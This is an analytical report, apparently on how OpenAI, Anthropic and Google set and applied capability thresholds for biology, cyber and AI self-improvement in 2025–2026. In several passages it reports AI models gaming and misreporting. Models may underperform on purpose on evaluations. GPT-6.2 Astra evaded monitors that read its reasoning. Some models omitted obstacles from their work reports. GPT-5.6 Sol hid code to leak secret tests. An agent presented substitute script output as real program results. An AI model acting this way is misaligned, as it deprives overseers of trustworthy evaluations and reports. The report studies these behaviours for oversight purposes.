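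PostTrainBench Lite tests how well an AI agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. The agent chooses the training data, the method and how to use its intermediate results. OpenAI tests agents on 12 combinations of three small models and four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. An agent scores 0 if the raw model doesn't improve and 1 if it matches the developer's own instruction-tuned version. The score cannot go above 1, so the test can't measure how far an agent has surpassed that version. Another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives such attempts zero.

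All five tests have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate, or nearly so. None requires the model to decide which research question is worth months of work and a large share of the company's chips.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but said it was still below the indicative threshold for High, which must therefore have been at least 33 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 63% to 88%, so a model close to the threshold could score above or below it by chance.

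OpenAI also reported that Astra was strong at writing kernels and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up small training runs. It cautioned that NanoGPT results did not show that a model could design and operate a training run at the scale of a leading model, where a mistake can waste far more than a few hours on one chip. As in biology, Astra might have underperformed on purpose without OpenAI noticing.

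### The High flag of November 17

According to OpenAI, none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High in self-improvement, and neither had GPT-6 Astra in September. In its November 17 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets the High threshold" and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. This is a confirmed flag, unlike OpenAI's first High flags in biology and cyber.

OpenAI based the decision on its tests for High and some additional assessments. The decision does not necessarily mean that the model's research ability jumped in the 11 weeks after September. If OpenAI kept the same debugging threshold, Astra had been between one and nine bugs short of it, so a very small improvement, as little as one more bug, may have been enough to reach it.

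Outside evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's research ability is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the model came first on TasteVal, a benchmark of "research taste", or judgement about experiments. He adds that the benchmark may mostly measure experimental design, that another writer had found serious problems with it, and that the model may have had access to some of the answers. He also thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This last trait is a particular problem for AI research, because a model could score well on automatically graded tests and still be frustrating to work with.

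Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks are not AI engineering, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's flag, but it is a reason to doubt that a model at High could take over a whole research job.

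OpenAI called this the first such model it was "deploying externally", and that qualification matters more here than it would in biology. A model can help a stranger make a weapon only once the stranger has access to it, but it can speed up OpenAI's research as soon as staff use it, and staff had been using the GPT-6.2 models internally. OpenAI therefore had its first model at High by November 17, and possibly earlier.

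The framework required little new at this level, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models. It had also strengthened internal precautions against misuse and against the models taking unauthorised harmful actions. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for declaring the threshold openly, but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough "if it mattered most".

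OpenAI's own results give his doubts some support. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Such omissions could damage research even if the model had no bad intentions, since a researcher who trusts an incomplete report may build the next experiment on a result that doesn't hold.

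### The "research intern" and the speed of research

In September 2026 OpenAI also described its "automated research intern", AI agents that work alongside its researchers, and reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had about four times the research labour of its staff alone, though its research would not necessarily have gone four times as fast.

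Much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and of deciding what to try next. Suppose that agents speed up a share *p* of a project by a factor of *s* and leave the rest as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing and fixing code takes 60% of a project's time and agents make that part 4.1 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4.1) ≈ 1.83). Even if the coding took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. The 60% share is an illustration, but a similar limit applies to any project that agents speed up only in part.

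An agent-workday may also be worth much less than a human one. People often give agents jobs they would not have bothered to do themselves. They throw away some of the results and have to check the rest. If checking each agent-workday took half an hour, checking 3.1 of them would take about a fifth of a researcher's eight-hour day.

OpenAI's decision to keep Astra below High in September suggests a similar discount. High is the level at which each researcher in effect gains one good research engineer. If Astra was doing most of the agents' work and the ratio of 3.1 was typical of OpenAI's researchers, then either an agent-workday was worth less than about a third of such an engineer's day, or the tests for High were stricter than the level's definition. In both cases, the ratio is a better measure of how much OpenAI uses its agents than of how much faster its research has become.

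### Anthropic's determinations

Throughout this period, Anthropic reported that its models had not crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. The evidence for this conclusion changed during 2026.

In February, Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model was scoring near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low.

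The sample of sixteen is so small that even if they all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The people surveyed also work for the company whose safeguards depend on the answer, although they know best what the job involves. The bigger problem is that a model could speed up research by doing some common, slow tasks very well, without being able to replace a junior researcher, which requires doing every part of the job adequately.

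In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was well below the level of the company's engineers and that its abilities were on the expected trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 and was "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. It found that Claude Fable 5.1, the version before November's Fable 5.2, also remained well below the company's researchers and engineers, and that the model's ability to speed up Anthropic's research was in line with current trends. For both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added that METR's outside testing was consistent with its assessment.

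Comparing progress with a trend is better than a survey because it measures the speed of progress itself, but the result depends on which years the trend covers. If AI has been gradually speeding up research since 2025, the recent trend already includes some of that help, and a new model can contribute a good deal to research progress while staying exactly on trend. A trend fitted only to earlier years would be a better test, though that test would also count gains from more chips and staff.

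Anthropic and OpenAI also used different thresholds. Anthropic asked whether a model could replace researchers, while OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to be as useful to each researcher as a good assistant. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold and still be far from replacing any researcher, so the two companies' conclusions in late 2026 are compatible, even for models of similar ability.

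### How much outsiders can check

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports tests by Irregular and SecureBio in cyber and biology, but only OpenAI's own five tests for self-improvement. Outsiders cannot repeat the most relevant of those five, because they use bugs from OpenAI's private experiments and kernels for its private hardware. A critic can fairly object that OpenAI set the threshold, wrote the tests and graded the model.

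Companies allow some outside testing but limit what the testers can see or publish. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested both the final model and a version without its usual restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered questions about its internal work. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, as it had for an earlier review.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This matters for research automation because a model can improve an experiment's measure of success without solving the problem, even though there is usually no hidden answer to steal. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated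 these abilities again in public models in November, three days after the GPT-6.2 launch, but the models that matter most for self-improvement may be unreleased.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, is probably the most direct outside check that any developer has allowed in this domain. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

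Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable and will be hard to get around. The best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is a record of what the company discovered and how, which is also what its competitors would most like to have. A biosecurity tester can withhold a few dangerous details and still publish useful scores, but an AI company that withholds its most sensitive research details may be withholding most of the evidence.

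### The Critical threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that can improve AI through fully automated research. The framework gives two signs of this. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at this speed.

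The second sign would come very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would meet the definition only after about three generations of models at the faster pace, progress that would have taken 15 months in 2024. The framework's halt on development would not apply until then, when the models doing the research would be several generations more capable than the ones for which OpenAI had designed its existing safeguards. OpenAI might also find it hard to tell how much of the faster progress the AI had caused, because the company would probably have added chips and staff as well.

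OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and intends the first sign to come earlier. It can also raise a precautionary flag, as it did for Astra in cyber, but to do that it needs a way to notice when it can no longer rule out Critical. It had tests for this in biology. For self-improvement, its GPT-6.2 system card lists tests only for High, and those it used in September measure parts of an engineer's job. A model could get the top score on all of them whether it still depended on people to choose the research or already chose it well.

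## Why biology was flagged before cyber and autonomy

OpenAI first flagged a model as High in biology in July 2025, in cyber in February 2026 and in AI self-improvement in November 2026. Some of those closest to the decisions describe the order of the dangers differently. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, has a section headed "AI cyber capabilities came first". In the same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. Anthropic had adopted stronger safeguards for biology a year earlier. When it wrote that some AI risks were "already here", both of its examples concerned hacking.

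The two orders are compatible, because a company can add safeguards before it has seen the danger. This doesn't explain why developers did that for biology but waited for stronger evidence in cyber and AI research. The reason may be what language models learned first, how bad a pandemic would be, how hard biological danger is to test, or how many legitimate users the safeguards would annoy.

### Advice came before reliable action

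Language models learn mostly from text, so they became good at explaining tasks before they became good at doing them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers define their biology threshold as giving non-experts specialised knowledge and help with troubleshooting. A model can give this help in conversation while the user does the physical work and keeps the project going for months. To reach OpenAI's High level in cyber, a model has to do the work itself, and one bad mistake among many steps can ruin the attempt.

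If this is why biology came first, a model should be better at advice than at action even within biology, and ChatGPT agent was. The seven experts who tested it for OpenAI in July 2025 rated it about as good as a specialist at answering questions, but weaker at tasks such as operating biological design software. SecureBio's testers saw an extreme case in which the agent could not install or run a design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results.

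The same system card includes a cyber test that separates knowing how an attack works from being able to carry it out. OpenAI asked its models to break into a simulated online shop, and none succeeded, either without help or with a rough plan of the attack. They succeeded reliably only when OpenAI gave them part of the code.

Cyber scores should then have jumped once models could work for hours without losing track, and they did. OpenAI's hacking score rose steeply in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained to work coherently over millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in a single task. GPT-5.3-Codex is even better evidence. It was no better than GPT-5.2-Codex at hacking puzzles and scored about the same on biology, but it completed more of the simulated network attacks. In one of them, it had to control a machine through an unreliable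 connection, with a lot of guessing and waiting. OpenAI thought the route of that attack was fairly simple but carrying it out was hard.

Developers also had a commercial reason to train the skills used in hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that advanced hacking ability emerged when companies trained models to be software engineers. They expect something similar in biology, because the leading companies now want their models to do biological research.

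The results at the Critical level also fit this account. In biology, published knowledge is not enough to reach Critical. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, found in 2025 that ChatGPT agent could combine the literature on new threats but gave no significant help in designing feasible ones. By September 2026, OpenAI's models could work on an attack for more than a day, and cyber reached Critical first.

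Google's sequence is harder to reconcile with this account, since its models reached the cyber alert threshold before the biology one. This is probably because Google's cyber alert depended on short challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hardest challenges but failed all 13 simulations of a whole attack. Google's order is therefore at most weak evidence against the account.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to the models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them, so the models' good advice was not yet helping novices much in practice. The models' early progress in biological knowledge can explain why biology was the first domain to look dangerous on tests, but it does not show that biology was the first to become dangerous.

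### A pandemic would be worse than a cyberattack

A company may reasonably act on a small chance of a very large harm. Let *p* be the probability that a model without safeguards leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a biological catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as a cyber one and the safeguards cost the same, the company should adopt safeguards for biology at a twentieth of the probability that would justify them for cyber.

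Developers have said that they reason in roughly this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he concentrates more on biology than on cyber because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and cyber defenders have some hope of keeping up with attackers. In 2025, Anthropic had also said that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had removed some of the practical obstacles to a biological attack. OpenAI admitted in June 2025 that its biology assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon, but said it would act anyway "given the stakes". These statements explain where the companies put their effort, but they are less direct evidence of why any one model was flagged.

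Society can also respond faster to cyber risks than to biological ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks of early access may be enough for software companies to find and fix flaws in their products, whereas vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare. Early warning is therefore more valuable in biology.

If severity mattered, developers should have accepted weaker evidence for a flag in biology than in other areas. OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show this. In August it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although the model was barely better than o3. In December it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cyber because the model still made occasional mistakes. Anthropic likewise did not flag Claude Opus 4.6 for AI research in February 2026, although it admitted that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out.

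Anthropic has continued to act early in biology. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on LessWrong, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model meets the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for new weapons. Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapons.

The cautious wording of the biology flags is weaker support than it seems, because OpenAI's first cyber flag and its first warning about Critical were also precautions. In that warning, OpenAI compared its response to the preparations it had made for biology in June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle". By then it was apparently willing to act without certainty in cyber as well.

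Severity does not fully explain the order in which developers flagged these risks. A model that could help design a new pandemic agent would be more dangerous than one that could help a novice copy a known agent, so if severity were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have been quick to raise a precautionary flag at the Critical level. It instead placed GPT-6 Astra below Critical based on four tests with preliminary thresholds, while conceding that it probably could not detect a model that was underperforming on purpose. Severity also does not explain why AI research came last, even though developers worry that automated research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

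### Biology tests could not clear a model

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a test that the model fails. In biology, models began passing such tests early. SecureBio built the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test with 57 virologists, and several models already outperformed most of the experts when it was published, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Developers had little other evidence to rely on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, had found the existing studies new, often speculative, and limited in their methods. In a statement quoted by Ho and Berg, Anthropic said it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model's growing weapons-related knowledge had made it impossible to clearly rule out the danger.

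A trial in a real laboratory might have settled the question, but the one that began in June 2025 had been slow and expensive to organise. In cyber, a company can write harder challenges in much less time and watch the model fail them. It can also safely let the model attack real software on an isolated machine, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. SecureBio similarly argues that a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and use it within a computer system, whereas biological harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. It expects biological danger to emerge gradually, with no single clear line.

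On this account, biology flags should come early and remain precautionary, while cyber flags should come later and be easier to confirm. OpenAI's record fits this well. The company confirmed that Astra was at Critical in cyber within a month of its first warning, but by September 2026 it had still not confirmed a High flag in biology after more than a year. Its first flag for AI self-improvement was a confirmed one, which also fits, because OpenAI can watch its own researchers use a model.

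If Google issued its biology alert because of doubt, better evidence should have led it to withdraw the alert. Google did withdraw it in November 2025, but it had changed its threshold in the meantime, so new evidence may not have been the deciding factor.

The domains differ in degree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers still do not know which combination of cyber tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. They also lack an agreed standard for a well-protected target, which is what made Astra difficult to judge. Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a developer can decide that a model meets a biology threshold without a conclusive experiment.

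A more basic problem is that a developer in doubt can decide either to raise a flag or not to. Anthropic was also short of good tests for AI research by February 2026, but it raised no flag there. The lack of a good test can explain why a developer was unsure about biology, but not why it chose caution.

### Biology safeguards affected fewer users

That choice may have been easier in biology because it put less revenue at risk. Few customers ask an AI model for help with dangerous viruses, while many use it to write and test software. Developers have not publicly given this as a reason for the order, and they would have little incentive to do so, but their descriptions of their safeguards give it some support.

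Security staff and criminals often ask for the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum calls detecting malicious intent in cyber "very difficult", because a filter may need information about who is asking and what system they want to test. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for programmers, warns that the filters may sometimes catch legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected the filters to affect a very small portion of traffic.

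Filtering is easier in biology. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the security non-profit NTI, Teran explains that OpenAI expected anyone making a weapon to need weeks or months of help, so it could look for long patterns of suspicious use. Amodei put the cost of the filters at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and worried that competitors might drop their filters to save money.

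OpenAI also chose different defaults for biology and cyber. It withheld detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, including many people with good reasons to ask, but let anyone who had logged in use the advanced cyber functions, and required proof of identity only from people who often used the riskier ones. The looser cyber default would fit a wish to avoid driving away programmers. That wish could also have led OpenAI to delay the cyber flag until February, when it launched a programme for trusted users, but GPT-5.2-Codex had missed OpenAI's standard for consistency in December, which is enough to explain the delay.

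Fairly strong evidence suggests that cost was not a main reason biology was flagged first. On paper, a High flag in AI self-improvement required almost nothing that OpenAI was not already doing. If cost had set the order, that flag should have come early, but it came last. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public although its policy did not require this, and gave up a good deal of revenue. Much of the expense of a first flag also has nothing to do with users. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4, and it would have needed similar protection whichever domain had come first.

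Cost probably affected the safeguards themselves more than the order in which the domains were flagged. A low cost can still strengthen the argument from severity, because a low *C* and a high *L* both reduce the probability at which a company should act. If biology safeguards cost a fifth as much as cyber ones and the harm would be 20 times as great, the company should act at a hundredth of the probability. Neither company has published the share of legitimate requests that its filters block in each domain, so outsiders can't tell whether *C* differs by close to that much.

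### Which explanations survive

The best explanation is that models learned enough biology to pass the written tests before they could carry out long cyberattacks, and developers then had no quick way to show that the models were harmless. Because the possible harm was so great, developers treated that doubt as a reason to act. The same factors also explain why cyber overtook biology at the Critical threshold. Once models could work reliably for many hours, testers could watch them break into real systems, while in biology OpenAI still had tests that its models failed.

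It is much harder to say how much each part contributed, because biology combined all of them. Chemical weapons would make a useful comparison, because help with them is also largely a matter of knowledge and hard to test, but an attack would usually kill far fewer people. If developers had assessed chemistry separately and left it unflagged, that would be good evidence that severity was part of why they flagged biology. But OpenAI puts chemistry and biology in one category and uses its biology tests for both, because biology is the more severe threat. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4.

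A larger laboratory trial with current models could help show whether developers flagged biology first because the potential harm was severe or because good tests were lacking. If the trial found no benefit for novices and developers then removed their biology safeguards, the lack of good tests would have been the main reason for the safeguards. If developers kept the safeguards despite that result, severity would look more important. Google's response has been mixed, since it withdrew its alert but kept its safeguards. Developers could also publish the probability of danger at which they decided to flag each model, which would show directly whether they required less evidence in biology.

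The role of knowledge is the easiest to test, at least for future models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' cyber thresholds usually cover help for non-experts as well as fully automatic attacks, and it describes controlled trials that could measure such help. In mid-2025, a trial could have compared beginners trying to hack with and without a chatbot. If the chatbot had helped them as much as Claude Opus 4 helped people write plans for a biological weapon, that would have meant that models were already giving useful advice in both domains, and that cyber came later at OpenAI largely because the company had defined its High cyber threshold by automation.

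## How far the order depends on where each threshold was set

OpenAI's High threshold requires a different achievement in each of three areas. In biology, a model reaches High by giving a novice meaningful help with a known threat. In cyber, it has to remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, it has to help the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI has never said that these are equally hard, so the sequence of biology, cyber and AI research may partly reflect where the company set its thresholds.

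### The definitions side by side

The table summarizes the thresholds OpenAI set in April 2025, those in Google's April 2026 framework, and those in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | How much people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | A novice with basic technical training | Making a known biological or chemical threat | Most of the work |
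| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production of a regulated or new one | An expert's share, or nothing |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Any attacker | Larger-scale operations, for example through automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Little or nothing, in OpenAI's examples |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | At most, set a general goal |
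| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | The help of a very good mid-career research engineer | Direct the research |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Nobody | Fully automated AI research | Nothing |
| Anthropic, CBRN, 2025 | Someone with basic technical training | Obtaining and using a weapon | Most of the work |
| Anthropic, AI research, lower level, 2025 | Nobody | All the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Nothing, within that job |
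| Anthropic, AI research, 2026 | AI developers | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year | Any amount |
| Google, CBRN | People with low or medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Any amount |
| Google, cyber | Any attacker | Additional expected harm at severe scale, from high-impact attacks | Any amount |
| Google, manipulation | Anyone misusing the model | Large, systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour that lead to harm at severe scale | Any amount |
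| Google, AI research, acceleration | AI developers | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Any amount |
| Google, AI research, automation | Nobody | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Nothing |

The starting points for comparison also differ. OpenAI measures a novice's gain in biology against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The gain measured for a model released in 2025 therefore includes everything chatbots have added since 2021, even if the model is barely better than the one before it. For self-improvement, OpenAI compares models with its own researchers in 2024, so only about two years of progress counted towards the November 2026 flag. The cyber definition refers to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year.

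OpenAI's three High levels also differ in how close they are to a disaster. In biology, the company expects a model at High to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. In cyber, it expects more of the kinds of attacks that already happen. In self-improvement, High is mainly a milestone by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. A model could reach it without making any particular catastrophe much more likely that year.

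Google's recommendations for protecting model weights suggest that its own thresholds also differ in how dangerous a model must be to reach them. Google recommends security level 2+, on a scale adapted from RAND, for its biology, cyber and manipulation thresholds. For AI research, it recommends level 3 at the acceleration threshold and level 4 at the automation threshold, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more powerful ones. Google also considers who would try to steal the weights and how well society could defend itself, so the levels don't reflect danger alone. But they suggest that Google's models have not reached an AI research threshold partly because Google set those thresholds at a more dangerous point.

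*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold in cyber vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might make human hackers much more capable before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording partly allows for this, since it says "including by automating", but the three tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex measured only what a model could do by itself.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers only models that replicate and cause severe harm without using abilities that OpenAI tracks under other categories. A model that spread by hacking would therefore count under cyber, even though hacking may be the easiest way for a model to spread.

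### The flags in order

The table lists the first flag at each level and any change in its status. It omits Google's alerts, which are weaker claims, except the August 2025 biology alert, when Google also could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. It also omits later models at a level their developer had already flagged, such as GPT-5 in biology, or GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which EconoTimes reported at Critical in cyber and High in biology.

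| Date | Model | Domain | Level | Kind of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN | ASL-3 | Precautionary |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| August 1, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | CBRN | Alert, CCL not ruled out | Precautionary, withdrawn in November 2025 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber | High | Precautionary |
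| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Biology and chemistry | Threshold for known weapons | Confirmed |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber | Critical | Precautionary |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber | Critical | Confirmed |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | AI self-improvement | High | Confirmed |

### Counting only confirmed flags

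If only confirmed flags count, OpenAI's order becomes cyber in September 2026, then AI self-improvement in November. Biology drops out because OpenAI was still treating it as High only as a precaution in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The cyber date might be somewhat earlier, because OpenAI wrote in August that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at High, which could mean it had confirmed that level, but cyber would come first either way.

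Biology leads again when Anthropic is included in the count, since the company concluded in June 2026 that its new models met the threshold for known weapons. But biology leads because Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber. Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, would very probably have met OpenAI's definition of High, so a similar threshold at Anthropic would have produced a confirmed cyber flag two months before the biology one.

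A count of confirmed flags has its own bias, because it favours domains such as cyber, where proof is quick.

### Comparing the upper levels

Cyber is the only domain in which a developer has flagged a model at an upper level. In biology, two companies have published decisions about the upper level. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical, and Anthropic placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 below its threshold for new weapons. In AI research, OpenAI has flagged only the High level, which is below Critical.

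The upper levels, like the lower ones, are not equally hard to reach in every domain. The first part of OpenAI's Critical definition in cyber is finding zero-days in hardened software. Skilled human teams already do this, though a model has to do it in many systems and without human help. In biology, a model has to help an expert create a new threat comparable to the worst known agents, or make a regulated or new one with no human help. As far as the public knows, hardly anyone has done the first and nobody has done the second. Models may have reached Critical first in cyber partly because that definition is closer to what people can already do.

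The wording of a threshold is also a poor guide to how soon models will reach it. The critic who found the High threshold in cyber vague thought Critical sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the definition of Critical, OpenAI decided that a model had reached it.

### Applying one developer's definition to another's models

In biology, OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's 2025 threshold are nearly the same. Both cover models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. Under OpenAI's definition, Claude Opus 4 would probably have been rated High as a precaution in May 2025, eight weeks before ChatGPT agent was.

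The companies' rules for uncertain cases make more difference. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for any model it could not show to be far enough below the threshold. When OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, it described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices. Under Anthropic's rule, deep research would probably have needed the stronger safeguards, and biology's lead over cyber at OpenAI would have been more than 11 months instead of almost seven.

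Google's definition could move biology earlier or later in the order, depending on how "additional expected harm at severe scale" is read. Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that killed five million people, the additional expected harm would be 5,000 deaths, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe. On this reading, a developer could justify every biology flag of 2025 by citing a very small increase in the probability of such a pandemic.

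In practice, Google seems to want better evidence that the model helps. When it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold, it considered early results from the laboratory trial, which also included o3 and Claude Opus 4 and found little benefit for novices. By the same reasoning, the 2025 flags at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have counted. OpenAI's first cyber flag might not have counted either, because Google kept Gemini 3.1 Pro below its cyber threshold that month, and that model's coding scores were similar to those of the model OpenAI flagged. In that case, the first model over any of Google's thresholds would most likely have been Mythos Preview or Astra, both in cyber.

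The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of cyber thresholds, published in February 2026, allows some further checks.

| Definition | Model | Would the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very probably, since engineers with no security training obtained a working exploit overnight |
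| Meta: finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably, though two supervised successes are little evidence of reliability |
| Meta: breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not shown, because the simulated networks had no active defenders |

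The same comparison includes a passage from Anthropic's older policy about models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". One of its examples is running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic listed this as an ability to investigate but attached no ASL-3 requirement to it. If it had been a formal threshold, the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would have been a fair reason for a precautionary flag, nearly three months before OpenAI's. Anthropic could also have argued against a flag because the campaign involved spying rather than destruction, and biology would have come first either way.

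The definitions of the AI research thresholds differ greatly, and a rough calculation helps to compare them. It assumes that chips matter as much as people, so that the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. If a model gives every researcher one good assistant, as at OpenAI's High level, labour at most doubles and research goes at most about 1.4 times as fast (√2 ≈ 1.41). Anthropic's 2026 threshold requires the speed of progress to double, which would take four times the labour. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, progress at five times the 2024 speed, would take 25 times the labour.

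A model can clearly reach OpenAI's High threshold and still be well short of Anthropic's. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and how much this speeds up progress depends on how much an agent's day is worth. Suppose progress grows with the square root of total labour. If an agent's day were worth a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount and progress would be about twice as fast, which is Anthropic's threshold. If it were worth a third as much, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, which is closer to OpenAI's High. The square root is an assumption, and the true relationship could be weaker or stronger.

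### How revisions changed the possible order

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework removed persuasion and autonomous replication from the list of possible flags and changed the threshold for biology. Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High in biology by helping an expert develop a new weapon. Helping experts with new threats now counts only at Critical, so a model useful mainly to experts would get its first flag much later. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, while Anthropic and Google kept assessing them together with biology.

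The rewrite may have led to a model being rated High in cyber earlier. A model could reach the old High by developing valuable attacks on well-protected targets without human help, whereas the new definition mentions "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI found in mid-2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could not attack hardened targets from start to finish, so by that criterion alone, Astra might have been the first model rated High. But a model could also reach the old level by carrying out a detailed attack plan, and GPT-5.3-Codex's results on simulated networks came closer to that.

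At Anthropic, the revisions mattered most for AI research. In March 2025 the company split its AI research threshold into a lower level, for fully automating entry-level research, and an upper level, for dramatically accelerating the growth of AI. On February 10, 2026, it published its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but warned that the lower level was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Its threshold for AI research is based on doubling the rate of progress, which resembles the old upper level.

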